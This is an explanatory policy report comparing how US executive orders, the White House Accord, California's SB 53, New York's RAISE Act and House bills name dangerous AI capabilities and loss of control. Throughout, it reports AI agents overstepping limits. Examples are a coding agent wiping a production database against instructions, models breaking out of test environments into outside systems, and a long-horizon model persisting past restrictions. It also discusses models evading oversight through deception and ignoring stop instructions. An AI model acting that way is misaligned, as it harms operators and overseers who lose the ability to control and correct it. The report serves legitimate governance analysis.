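# Which dangerous capabilities national AI policies name, and whether they include loss of control of autonomous agents

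## What do governments mean by a dangerous capability, and by loss of control?

Governments that regulate the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models, or plan to, usually start with a list of dangers. Most lists include help with weapons of mass destruction and with cyberattacks. Some add the manipulation of people, and some add loss of control, meaning AI systems that act outside anyone's control. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out how developers can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, includes all four. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, lists them as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

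The entries differ in kind. Help with weapons is a misuse risk, the risk that a person uses a model to do harm. It depends on a dangerous capability, which is something the model can do that could cause severe harm, whether or not it ever does it. Loss of control concerns systems that escape human direction, and it is much harder to define. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) call it one of the most discussed risks of advanced AI and one of the hardest to analyse concretely. They argue that neither the EU Code nor California's main AI safety law, SB 53, defines it fully enough to guide consistent oversight.

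### Frontier models and long-running agents

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. General-purpose means that the same model can write software, translate a contract and answer questions about chemistry, so one model can raise several dangers at once. Because the most capable models change every few months, laws often use a compute threshold instead, applying a rule to models trained with more than a set amount of computation, commonly 10^25 or 10^26 arithmetic operations. This threshold only indirectly measures what a model can do.

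A model on its own turns an input into an output. It becomes an agent when someone connects it to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and lets it choose its own next step. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which drew on advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, defines an agent as a system that uses tools and acts on its surroundings to pursue goals with little or no human oversight. An autonomous agent takes many actions without a person approving each one. A long-horizon agent is an autonomous agent that works on one task for hours, days or longer.

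The usual measure for such work is the "time horizon" that METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates for each model. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) explains it as the time a human needs for software tasks that the model solves with 50% probability. It therefore measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent takes, and an agent with a one-week horizon may finish the job in an hour. The scale is also uneven. Fithian found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

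Horizons have still grown fast. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. By November, recent models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length was doubling roughly every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). Faisal was describing a METR update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

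OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the company's limited internal use of a model built to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models stopped and went back to the user when they ran into a restriction. This one often kept trying, and the extra time gave it more chances to find a weakness. OpenAI's models also became worse at remembering their instructions as sessions grew longer. The ordinary safeguard, which blocks or queries one action at a time, could fail even when it worked as designed, because each step might look acceptable while the sequence led to a result that nobody would have approved. Many people think of human oversight as this kind of step-by-step approval, but a long unsupervised run removes most of it. OpenAI paused access and added a monitor that reviews the whole run. The company published examples but no rates, so its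 account shows that such failures happen but not how often.

### Capability, propensity and harm

Policy lists tend to mix capabilities, propensities and outcomes. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, define a capability as what a system can do under ideal conditions, when testers draw out its best performance and give it enough resources. A propensity is what the system tends to do in real use, with ordinary prompts and its safety mechanisms in place. An outcome is the harm that results, such as deaths, damage or a prolonged power outage.

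A bioweapons entry is mostly about capability, because a novice who wants to make a pathogen supplies the intention and the model needs no hostile tendency of its own. The main concern is CBRN uplift, meaning how much further the novice gets with the model than without it. Researchers can test for this by giving one group of people the model and another group only the internet, a design that Bengio and colleagues call an uplift study. Propensity matters somewhat, since developers train their models to refuse requests for help with bioweapons. But users sometimes get round a refusal with a carefully written prompt, so a cautious evaluation tests what the model could do if it complied.

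According to Bengio and colleagues, loss of control requires capability, propensity and opportunity together. An agent that looks after a company's servers, for example, would need the skill to plan over long periods, hide what it was doing and perhaps copy itself to other machines. It would also need a tendency to use those skills against its operators' wishes. Such a tendency can arise by accident. Researchers once trained a game-playing agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Finally, someone must have given the server agent the access it needs, such as an account with a cloud-computing provider and permission to rent more machines. The same model behind a customer-service chat window would have the same skills and tendencies but far less opportunity to use them.

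Some of these ingredients are already on government lists under other headings. Offensive cyber skills, for instance, could help a system resist attempts to shut it down, but a cyber entry covers only that component of loss of control. Opportunity depends on the organisation that deploys an agent, which decides what the agent can access, and not on the model. Stix and colleagues think policymakers should start by limiting access and permissions, above all in settings such as critical infrastructure and the military, because researchers have not agreed which capabilities lead to loss of control, or at what level. They concede that an agent with fewer permissions is less useful, and that there is economic pressure to grant more.

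Even careful drafters sometimes mix up capabilities and propensities. The EU Code lists them under separate headings. Among the examples that the law firm BCLP picks out, the ability to evade human oversight is listed as a capability, while "lawlessness" and misalignment with human intent are listed as propensities. Bengio and colleagues, however, include deception in a table of capabilities but define it as a behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others. The confusion is understandable, since any model that deceives people unprompted has also shown that it can. But a tester who instructs a model to deceive, and sees it succeed, still doesn't know whether it would do so unprompted.

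### What counts as loss of control

Bengio and colleagues reserve "loss of control" for cases where one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Ordinary safety work uses the phrase more loosely. It can describe a driver whose car skids, and Stix and colleagues found that in cybersecurity it can mean no more than unauthorised access to personal data.

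Both halves of that definition exclude many cases. A criminal gang that steers a stolen model has control of it, so the case is misuse, however great the damage. (Misuse could turn into loss of control if a person set a system loose on purpose.) An agent that an engineer can switch off at little cost does not meet the second half, whatever it did beforehand. The second half has changed since the 2025 edition of the same report, which used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control". Stix and colleagues pointed out that this left it unclear whether a case would count as loss of control if recovery were possible but ruinously expensive. It does count under the 2026 definition, although the 2026 glossary still uses the older phrase.

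Control also differs from alignment, which means that a system pursues what its developers intend. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) note in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that a perfectly aligned system would remain controllable, but a misaligned one might too if the safeguards around it were strong enough. A government can therefore regulate for control without first determining whether models have the wrong goals.

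Loss of control can be active or passive. In the active kind, as Uuk and colleagues describe it, AI systems evade or oppose human oversight, for example by concealing what they do or resisting correction. In the passive kind, people hand over important decisions because they trust the systems and because their competitors are doing the same, and the decisions become too complex or opaque for people to step in effectively. For example, a bank might let agents run its lending and, some years later, have no employees who could take the work back. Bengio and colleagues confine their chapter on loss of control to the active kind, so a drafter who uses their definition will also emphasise that kind.

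Some cases don't fit neatly into either category, because control could be lost without an agent rebelling or management deciding to give it up. Carlucci and colleagues studied internal deployment, a developer's use of a model inside the company, by modelling a generic AI developer from public documents. Its coding agents can change the company's software and infrastructure, potentially including the systems that train and test new models. Reviewers check the changes one at a time, but Carlucci and colleagues found no public record of anyone responsible for monitoring their combined effect. They consider control lost once people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the agents' changes in time to prevent serious harm. The case is hypothetical and is not a finding about any real company, which may have controls that it does not publish.

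Stix and colleagues sort by degree instead. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios of loss of control, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough for an estimate of economic cost. They then plotted the 12 by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to stop the harm), and arrived at three categories:

- Deviation is a departure from what people wanted that does limited harm and is easy to contain. In one real case a coding agent wiped a production database after explicit instructions to change nothing.
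- Bounded loss of control does great damage and is difficult, though possible, to contain. In one scenario from the literature an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, hospitals and ports slow to a crawl, and people get the systems offline only after a struggle.
- Strict loss of control is permanent and affects humanity as a whole. The main example is human extinction.

The paper includes deviation in its scheme but does not count it as loss of control, though it allows that some deviations may be early warnings of worse. The threshold for loss of control is about $1.4 billion of damage, a figure adapted from a US government assessment of national-level threats, and the paper reports no known real event that had reached it by 2025. It classifies eight of its 12 scenarios as bounded loss of control and four as strict. For lack of better data, its plot uses the same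 cost estimate for severity and persistence. The plot therefore cannot show a mild harm that nobody can stop, which is roughly what passive loss of control would look like in its early years.

### Four ways to name a danger

A government that wants a danger in its rules can name it in four ways, with quite different effects.

1. As a trigger: a capability brings a model under the rule, whether or not the model has done any harm. US Executive Order 14409 does this with advanced cyber capabilities.
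2. As a risk to assess: the developer must examine the danger and, usually, reduce it. The EU Code treats loss of control this way.
3. As an incident to report: the duty begins when something happens. Loss of control is among the "critical safety incidents" in California's SB 53.
4. As a forbidden outcome: the law prohibits the result itself, or the release of a model likely to bring it about.

A single law can cover both dangerous capabilities and loss of control. SB 53 also requires developers to publish safety frameworks that assess catastrophic risk, and Carlucci and colleagues interpret this requirement as including loss of control.

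Bioweapons uplift works well enough as a trigger because it is a capability. Loss of control is not itself a capability, so a regulator would have to choose a component skill to represent it, and researchers disagree even about whether a system must be able to copy itself. Passive loss of control is poorly suited to incident reporting because it may not happen on any particular day. After strict loss of control, nobody would be able to enforce a ban on it, so the ban could only work by stopping something earlier.

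Whether a government's policy "includes" loss of control therefore depends on which kind of entry is meant. For example, a coding agent might ignore an instruction to stop until an engineer cuts off its access ten minutes later. A cyber-capability trigger would cover the model only if its hacking skills were strong enough, regardless of this episode. A duty to assess loss of control would have required the developer to consider such behaviour beforehand. A duty to report would apply only if the legal definition covered a mere deviation and did not require actual harm. A ban on the outcome would not apply if it used the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, because the engineer regained control with almost no difficulty.

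## Which capabilities does the United States executive branch name?

The US executive branch has set out its concerns about advanced AI in two executive orders, two national security memoranda, a strategy paper and a pledge that company leaders signed with the president. None of these is a statute. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies, and a national security memorandum does much the same for defence and intelligence. A later president can cancel either without a vote in Congress, so the list of dangerous capabilities has changed with the administration. In 2023 the list included models that evade human control. In June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered agencies to measure only one capability in models, skill at hacking.

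### Evading human control in the 2023 order

The oldest of these lists is part of a definition. In the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which most people know as Executive Order 14110, President Joe Biden's administration defined a "dual-use foundation model". The term covered general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. To qualify, a model also had to be very good at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health and safety, or be easy to modify so that it became good at them. The definition gave three examples of how a model might pose such a risk:

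- by making it much easier for non-experts to design, produce, obtain or use CBRN weapons
- by enabling powerful cyberattacks, through automatic discovery and exploitation of weaknesses in a wide range of targets
- by "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation"

The definition introduced its examples with "such as", so officials could have counted other dangers too. Safeguards did not exempt a model, so a chatbot that refused every question about nerve agents would still have qualified if it knew enough about them. Even in its third example, the definition therefore concerned what a model could do rather than how it tended to behave.

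It isn't clear from the definition whose evasion the drafters meant. The model itself might deceive the people in charge of it, for instance by hiding what it had done to a company's servers, or it might help a person escape oversight, perhaps by disguising what an automated trading system was doing. "Permitting" fits both readings, but the first seems more natural, since it would be odd to call a regulator's power over a bank "human control".

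Even on the first reading, the example is narrower than loss of control. It names a skill, which is only one of the three ingredients that Bengio and colleagues describe, and it covers only evasion by deception or obfuscation. It would not cover an agent that openly carried on after an instruction to stop, or a large group of agents whose work had become too fast for reviewers to follow, because neither would be deceiving anyone. Officials could have read "such as" to include these cases, but the text did not mention them.

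The order used this definition to require developers of the largest models to report to the government, with a provisional compute threshold of 10^26 operations. Their reports had to include the results of any tests of whether a model could copy or spread itself. Elsewhere the order mostly addressed more familiar dangers. Its opening principles mention biotechnology, cybersecurity and critical infrastructure. When it told the Commerce Department to develop benchmarks for harmful capabilities, it gave cybersecurity and biosecurity as the examples and did not mention evasion of control, which was part of the definition.

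Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on his first day back in office.

### Autonomous behaviour in the 2024 memorandum

Before that, the Biden administration had gone further on autonomy. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, dated October 24, 2024, carried out an instruction in Executive Order 14110. It made the AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the main contact for developers who volunteered their models for government testing before release.

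The memorandum has two lists of what the institute should look for. The general one covers "cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons, system autonomy, and other risks as appropriate", and leaves nuclear risk to the Department of Energy. The more specific one set a first assignment: within 180 days, and if companies cooperated, the institute was to test at least two frontier models before their release. It was to assess whether they could

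- aid offensive cyber operations
- speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons
- "autonomously carry out malicious behavior"
- take over the work of building and releasing other models that could do these things
- give rise to other risks that the institute identified.

The third item comes closer than anything else in these texts to naming a dangerous autonomous agent, but its scope depends on what "malicious" means. If a criminal tells an agent to empty bank accounts and it does so without supervision, its behaviour is both autonomous and malicious, but the case is one of misuse. If an agent deletes a company's records because it misread an instruction, its behaviour is autonomous and harmful, but few people would call it malicious. An agent that conceals a mistake from its operators falls between the two. A tester working from this list would have had to decide which of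 these cases to look for.

"System autonomy", in the general list, is by contrast too broad. It includes all three cases, but also an agent that works for a long time on its own and does nothing wrong. The fourth item in the specific list is limited to models that build other dangerous models. A system that sped up AI research in general would count only if the models it helped to make had capabilities of the kinds on the list.

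Autonomy also received less institutional support than the other dangers. The memorandum directed the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks, to develop classified tests of models' cyber capabilities. The Department of Energy was to do the same for nuclear and radiological risks, and several agencies were to plan classified tests for chemical and biological risks. The public text does not assign anyone a classified test of autonomy, though the memorandum also has a classified annex. The topics of the institute's planned guidance for developers included how to measure capabilities relevant to biological weapons, chemical weapons and automated cyberattacks, and how to deal with models that people use to harass or impersonate others, but not how to measure autonomy.

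The Biden administration wrote that AI risks come from "deliberate misuse and accidents", and that systems without enough protection could cause harm even without malicious intent. The deadline for testing the first two models was April 22, 2025, three months after Trump took office, so the list is better evidence of the Biden administration's fears than of what the government later measured.

### Cyber and weapons in the 2025 AI Action Plan

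The Trump administration set out its own approach in July 2025. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) is a strategy paper made up mostly of recommendations to agencies, and it begins by praising the removal of "onerous" regulation, including Executive Order 14110. Its statement of danger comes much later. The most powerful systems, it warns, may soon pose new national security risks in areas such as cyberattacks and the development of CBRNE weapons, along with "novel security vulnerabilities". (The extra letter stands for explosives.)

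That list includes neither autonomy nor the evasion of human control. The plan again uses "such as", so the list is open in principle, but the reasoning around it is mainly about other countries. The plan argues that because the United States leads in AI, the risks in American models are likely to be a preview of what foreign adversaries will soon have. This argument supports finding out early whether a model can help someone build a weapon much more than it supports finding out whether the model can evade its developer's control.

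The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is in charge of the testing. LawAI, a legal research institute, notes that CAISI is the AI Safety Institute under a new name. Under the plan, CAISI has two main jobs in evaluating risk. It works with American developers to test frontier models for national security risks, alongside agencies with expertise in CBRNE and cyber. It also assesses foreign AI systems, including for possible "backdoors and other malicious behavior". A backdoor is a hidden feature that lets an outsider change what a system does. This second job involves models that act against their users, but the concern is a foreign government's influence on the design. CAISI also checks Chinese models for censorship and for agreement with the Communist Party's talking points.

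According to Steptoe's *National Security and the AI Action Plan*, a law firm's analysis, CAISI cannot issue regulations on any of this, though its findings could prompt agencies with that power to do so. The only firm requirement the plan recommends in this area is that institutions receiving federal research money buy synthetic DNA and similar material only from suppliers that screen orders and verify customers. The plan calls for enforcing this requirement rather than relying on voluntary promises. Its measures for the models themselves depend on cooperation between CAISI and the developers.

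### Control and interpretability as research problems

The Action Plan does mention control, in a chapter about accelerating innovation. The passage first acknowledges that the inner workings of frontier systems are poorly understood. Engineers know in general how a large language model works but often cannot explain why it produced a particular output, which makes any specific system's behavior hard to predict.

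The plan recommends three responses. First, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds speculative military research, would run a programme with CAISI and the National Science Foundation on "AI interpretability, AI control systems, and adversarial robustness". Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model, and adversarial robustness is a model's resistance to inputs designed to make it fail. The passage does not define "control systems". Second, the government would make the same topics priorities in its next research plan. Third, several agencies would organise a hackathon in which academics would test AI systems for transparency, effectiveness, "use control" and security weaknesses.

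The stated purpose of the research programme is to make AI more useful. According to the plan, unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence or other settings "where lives are at stake", and breakthroughs will remove that obstacle. This concern is reasonable and overlaps with loss of control, since a general who cannot predict a system may also be unable to stop it. LawAI welcomed the passage and thought each of its recommendations would probably help make frontier AI more secure. However, the programme does not require CAISI to test new models for resistance to shutdown or specify what should happen if a model fails.

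The plan also recommends that emergency response teams prepare for AI failures that could affect critical services, and that federal cybersecurity playbooks take AI into account. Those preparations could help if an agent went wrong inside a power company, for example, but the response would begin after the event and treat it as a type of cybersecurity incident.

### Hacking as the only test in Executive Order 14409

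The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), or Executive Order 14409, is the order that now comes closest to a federal review of frontier models. Trump signed it on June 2, 2026. The order is largely about defending computers. It tells agencies to strengthen government networks, hire more cybersecurity staff and set up a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to find software vulnerabilities and coordinate repairs. Its third section discusses frontier models.

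The order gives a group of agencies 60 days to create a classified process that will "assess the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models" and set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides which models qualify after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of the federal cybersecurity agency CISA and others. The order does not define "advanced cyber capabilities" or set a compute threshold. Because the benchmark is secret, outsiders cannot see the threshold, and developers learn the results only "as appropriate".

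This trigger is much narrower than the definition in Executive Order 14110, which gave three examples and left room for more. The June order names only one capability, with no wording that extends it to others, so the NSA director can't use it to designate a model for being unusually good at designing pathogens or at hiding its actions from its operators. CAISI can still test for weapons risks under the Action Plan, and the order doesn't change agencies' existing legal powers. But it doesn't mention CAISI, and NIST, CAISI's parent body, takes part only as one of several offices that the lead agencies consult.

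Designation also has modest consequences, because every step in the order's framework is voluntary. For example, a developer finishing a model that seems exceptionally good at finding software flaws may ask the government whether the model crosses the threshold. If it does, the developer may give federal agencies access for up to 30 days, and may work with them to choose trusted partners who will get the model early. The order adds that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence or permit for new models.

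*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, describes the 30 days as a period before release and calls the scheme a template that other governments could adapt. The scheme's text specifies that the period comes before the developer plans to release the model to other trusted partners, which may be well before the public gets it and so gives the government an earlier look. But if a company plans to keep a model for internal deployment, there is no such release for the period to precede. The company could still ask whether a model under development qualified, but nothing obliges it to.

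The order's use of trusted partners shows that the administration sees a designated model as a defensive resource as well as a danger. The order also directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. A model that can find weaknesses in a hospital's software can help the hospital fix them before an attacker exploits them. Whether the model tends to obey its operators does not matter in either role.

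The order mentions AI agents once, in a section on crime. It directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into computers, under the laws on identity fraud, computer intrusion and wire fraud. This includes "employing AI agents to unlawfully access data" for a criminal purpose. The section treats the agent as a tool of the person to be prosecuted. The order does not address agents that break into computers without being told to, although a model capable of this might well cross the NSA's cyber threshold.

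### The unpublished framework and the June memorandum

The 60-day period ended on August 1, 2026. The agencies completed their review framework that month but did not publish it. Because the arrangement is voluntary, the framework could in theory go beyond the order, for example by inviting developers to share test results on biological risks or on agents' behaviour. But the order ties the designation "covered frontier model" to cyber capabilities, so using those other results to designate a model would depart from the order. Without the framework's text, there is no basis for crediting the government with a broader list, though officials may discuss other dangers with the companies.

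Also in June, Trump signed a national security memorandum on AI. The White House fact sheet announcing it, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), mentions that in May the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) made agreements with eight leading AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks. It also presents the June order as a measure to strengthen cybersecurity and protect critical infrastructure. These achievements concern AI adoption and defense against attack, and they do not establish which dangerous capabilities the memorandum names, if any, or how it affects the 2024 testing list.

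### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The most recent text is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which came out of a meeting with six companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Trump and the companies' leaders signed it on September 29, 2026. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, so the title does not refer specifically to machines far more intelligent than people. The document is two pages long, including a page of signatures.

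Most of the Accord is procedural and concerns who checks whom. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Companies should have internal controls on their models, an internal team that makes sure the controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that oversees all of them.

The first layer does name dangers, however, as quoted in the Free Press Journal's *President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026). Companies are to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, in training and in deployment, around "areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats". They are also to ensure that no model will "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".

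The first half of that commitment is a familiar list, but it omits nuclear and radiological weapons, which were listed in 2024. The phrase "areas like" could still cover them. The mention of alignment is new. Earlier federal lists of dangers were about what models can do, but a company that monitors alignment also has to look at what they tend to do. The reference to training means that monitoring should begin before anyone outside the company has access.

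The second half comes closer to loss of control than anything in Executive Order 14409 or in the AI Action Plan's list of dangers. An agent that breaks into another company's server to finish a task has accessed a system in an unintended way, even if no criminal is involved. The companies also make a stronger commitment here, because they promise to ensure that unintended hacking does not happen, whereas they promise only to monitor for biological and chemical threats. Mascellino connects the wording to incidents that three of the signatories had disclosed. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into outside systems without authorisation, and OpenAI and Meta had reported tests in which models went beyond the environments meant to contain them.

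Still, unintended access is not loss of control as Bengio and colleagues define it, because the company may be able to end the episode within minutes. Stix and colleagues would call most such cases deviations. The four layers don't address whether people can stop or override a model, whether it resists correction, or how long it may work unsupervised. They also don't specify whose intentions count. If an agent wipes a database using a password its operator gave it, the operator intended the access but not the deletion. The omission is a little surprising because, according to the Free Press Journal, the summit followed suggestions from technology executives that the industry should slow the pace of frontier development or risk losing control.

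The Accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding". CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) reported that the signing came amid growing calls for tighter limits on the technology. The text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. For now, as Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, the companies are free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The structure of the audits supports this objection, because the outside auditor assesses whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. If a company chose controls that covered hacking and biology but not resistance to shutdown, they could still pass the audit.

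The companies have since accepted deadlines that may make the commitments more specific. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that they are to have external auditors by December 31, 2026, and that control standards and board reviews are due in January. (The list of companies now includes SpaceX in place of xAI, which is also Elon Musk's.) The minimum standards for internal controls, due by January 31, 2027, are the most likely place for the companies to define what "areas like" includes and to say whether their controls must detect a model that will not stop when told to.

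| Text | Date | Dangers named | Does loss of control appear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | October 2023; revoked January 2025 | CBRN weapons, offensive cyber operations, evasion of human control | In part, as evasion through deception or obfuscation |
| National security memorandum | October 2024 | Cyber operations; biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological risks; autonomous malicious behaviour; automated building of dangerous models | In part, through autonomy |
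| AI Action Plan | July 2025 | Cyberattacks, CBRNE weapons, novel security vulnerabilities | Not as a danger; control is a research topic |
| Executive Order 14409 | June 2026 | Advanced cyber capabilities | No |
| National security memorandum | June 2026 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Review framework under Executive Order 14409 | August 2026 | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | September 2026 | Cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats; unintended hacking or access | Not by name; unintended hacking or access is a weaker relative |

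## Which capabilities do American statutes and bills name?

American legislators name loss of control more often than the current executive branch does. California and New York have written a version of it into law, and several bills in Congress include it, although Congress has passed none of them. The wording varies widely. California requires developers to report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. A leading House bill has no such condition, and one Senate bill defines loss of control so broadly that it could include an agent that merely disobeys an instruction.

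### Catastrophic risk in California's SB 53

California enacted SB 53 on September 29, 2025, after experts reported to the governor on frontier AI. The law applies to developers who train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text, includes a finding in which the legislature warns of catastrophic risks from "both malicious uses and malfunctions" and gives hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as examples.

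Most of the duties depend on the term "catastrophic risk", which combines an amount of harm with a way of causing it. The risk must be foreseeable and material. The harm must be death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of property damage, and it must come from a single incident to which the developer's work on the model materially contributes. In that incident the model must do at least one of these things:

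- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
- evade "the control of its frontier developer or user".

SB 53's entry on unsupervised crime describes a dangerous autonomous agent more clearly than any of the federal executive texts. In its 2024 memorandum, the Biden administration asked testers to look for "malicious" behaviour without defining it, whereas SB 53 relies on the criminal law. Some difficulty remains because crimes such as theft usually require intent. If an agent empties a bank account because it misread an instruction, a human who made the same mistake might not be guilty of theft.

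This entry also omits cyberattacks that a model conducts under meaningful supervision, though most governments worry about them. If a gang directed a model step by step through an attack on a power grid, the attack would not obviously fit any of the three entries. Executive Order 14409 has nearly the opposite emphasis, since it concerns how well a model can hack, regardless of who directs it.

California's entry on evading control is broader than the one in Executive Order 14110, which required deception or obfuscation. Under the California law, an agent that openly kept going after being told to stop could qualify. But the definition requires a single incident, so it poorly fits passive loss of control, which happens gradually. The law also excludes risks from lawful federal government activity, so it presumably doesn't cover those from a military agent on an authorised mission.

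California requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce these risks. They must consider whether a model could evade control, but they set their own thresholds for the capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and they don't need the state's approval to release a model.

The list of dangers may also be slow to change. Each year the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but the law does not require the same review for "catastrophic risk" or "critical safety incident".

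### Injury, deception and internal use

California's law lists "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" as a critical safety incident but does not define "loss of control". Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

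One injured person is enough, so this threshold is far lower than the one for catastrophic risk. But financial damage alone is not enough. If an agent got out of its developer's servers and spent a week disabling a bank's computers, causing $800 million in damage but no injuries, this entry would not apply. A separate entry for harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about probably would not apply either, because the damage would be below $1 billion.

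A developer must also report unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that the model learned in training, but again only if it results in death or bodily injury. Only the entry on deception requires no harm. It covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, provided that the deception occurs outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

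That entry covers a model's propensity to deceive, since it excludes a model that deceives people only because a tester has set it up to do so. Unlike the entry on loss of control, it could produce an early warning. But it is still fairly narrow, because it does not cover an agent that deceives a customer and not its developer, or one that ignores its monitors without hiding anything. The developer also has to judge whether the episode raised the risk of a catastrophe, and two companies could reasonably disagree about the same event.

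SB 53 is stronger than Executive Order 14409 on internal deployment. The order offers the government early access to a model only before a planned release to others. Under SB 53, a large developer's framework must cover catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including "risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". The company must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of this risk every three months, unless it sets another reasonable schedule. Incident reports must also indicate whether the company was using the model internally.

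The public will see little of this information because the law exempts the incident reports and internal-use assessments from the California Public Records Act. From January 2027, the office will publish an annual summary of incidents without naming the companies.

### New York's move towards California

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and its final version is similar to California's law. *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a comparison by the law firm Morrison Foerster, finds that the two laws define catastrophic risk in the same way. New York's law therefore also covers crimes that a model commits without supervision and models that evade control. The computing and revenue thresholds also match, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, from the law firm Wiley.

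New York's amended act also counts a model deceiving its developer as an incident, with the same exception for tests and the same requirement of materially increased catastrophic risk (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). It adopts California's rule on internal use as well, so large developers must send the regulator summaries of their assessments of the risks from internal use every three months or on another agreed schedule (Cooley, *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026).

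Before the amendments, New York's reporting trigger was a "safety incident", which JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* describes as an event that gives demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The possible causes included autonomous behaviour, stolen or released model weights, failed safeguards and improper use. The definition required neither injury nor deception by the model. An agent renting servers for itself might have been reportable under that wording if the episode showed that critical harm had become more likely. When New York adopted California's terms, it made compliance simpler for companies that operate in both states but dropped a trigger that suited autonomous agents rather well.

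### Loss of control without injury in the House bills

The most developed proposal in Congress began as the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) wrote in June. Its definition of catastrophic risk has the same harm threshold as SB 53 and much the same three entries, including "evading control" of the developer or user. Its list of incidents differs from SB 53's by including "Loss of control of such model" with no mention of death or injury.

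On July 23 the two sponsors and four colleagues introduced the draft's provisions on frontier models as a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill adds cyber weapons to the entry on help with CBRN weapons, so it would cover the gang that directs a model through an attack on a power grid. It still counts loss of control as an incident without requiring that it cause harm, and it restores California's entry on deception.

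| Incident | SB 53 | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Only if it causes death or bodily injury | No harm needed | No harm needed |
| Unauthorised access to model weights | Only if it results in death or bodily injury | No harm needed | No harm needed |
| Deception of the developer to subvert controls | Outside tests, with materially increased catastrophic risk | No separate entry | Same conditions as SB 53 |
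| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about | Included | No separate entry | Included |
| Failure of risk-mitigation measures | No separate entry | Included | No separate entry |

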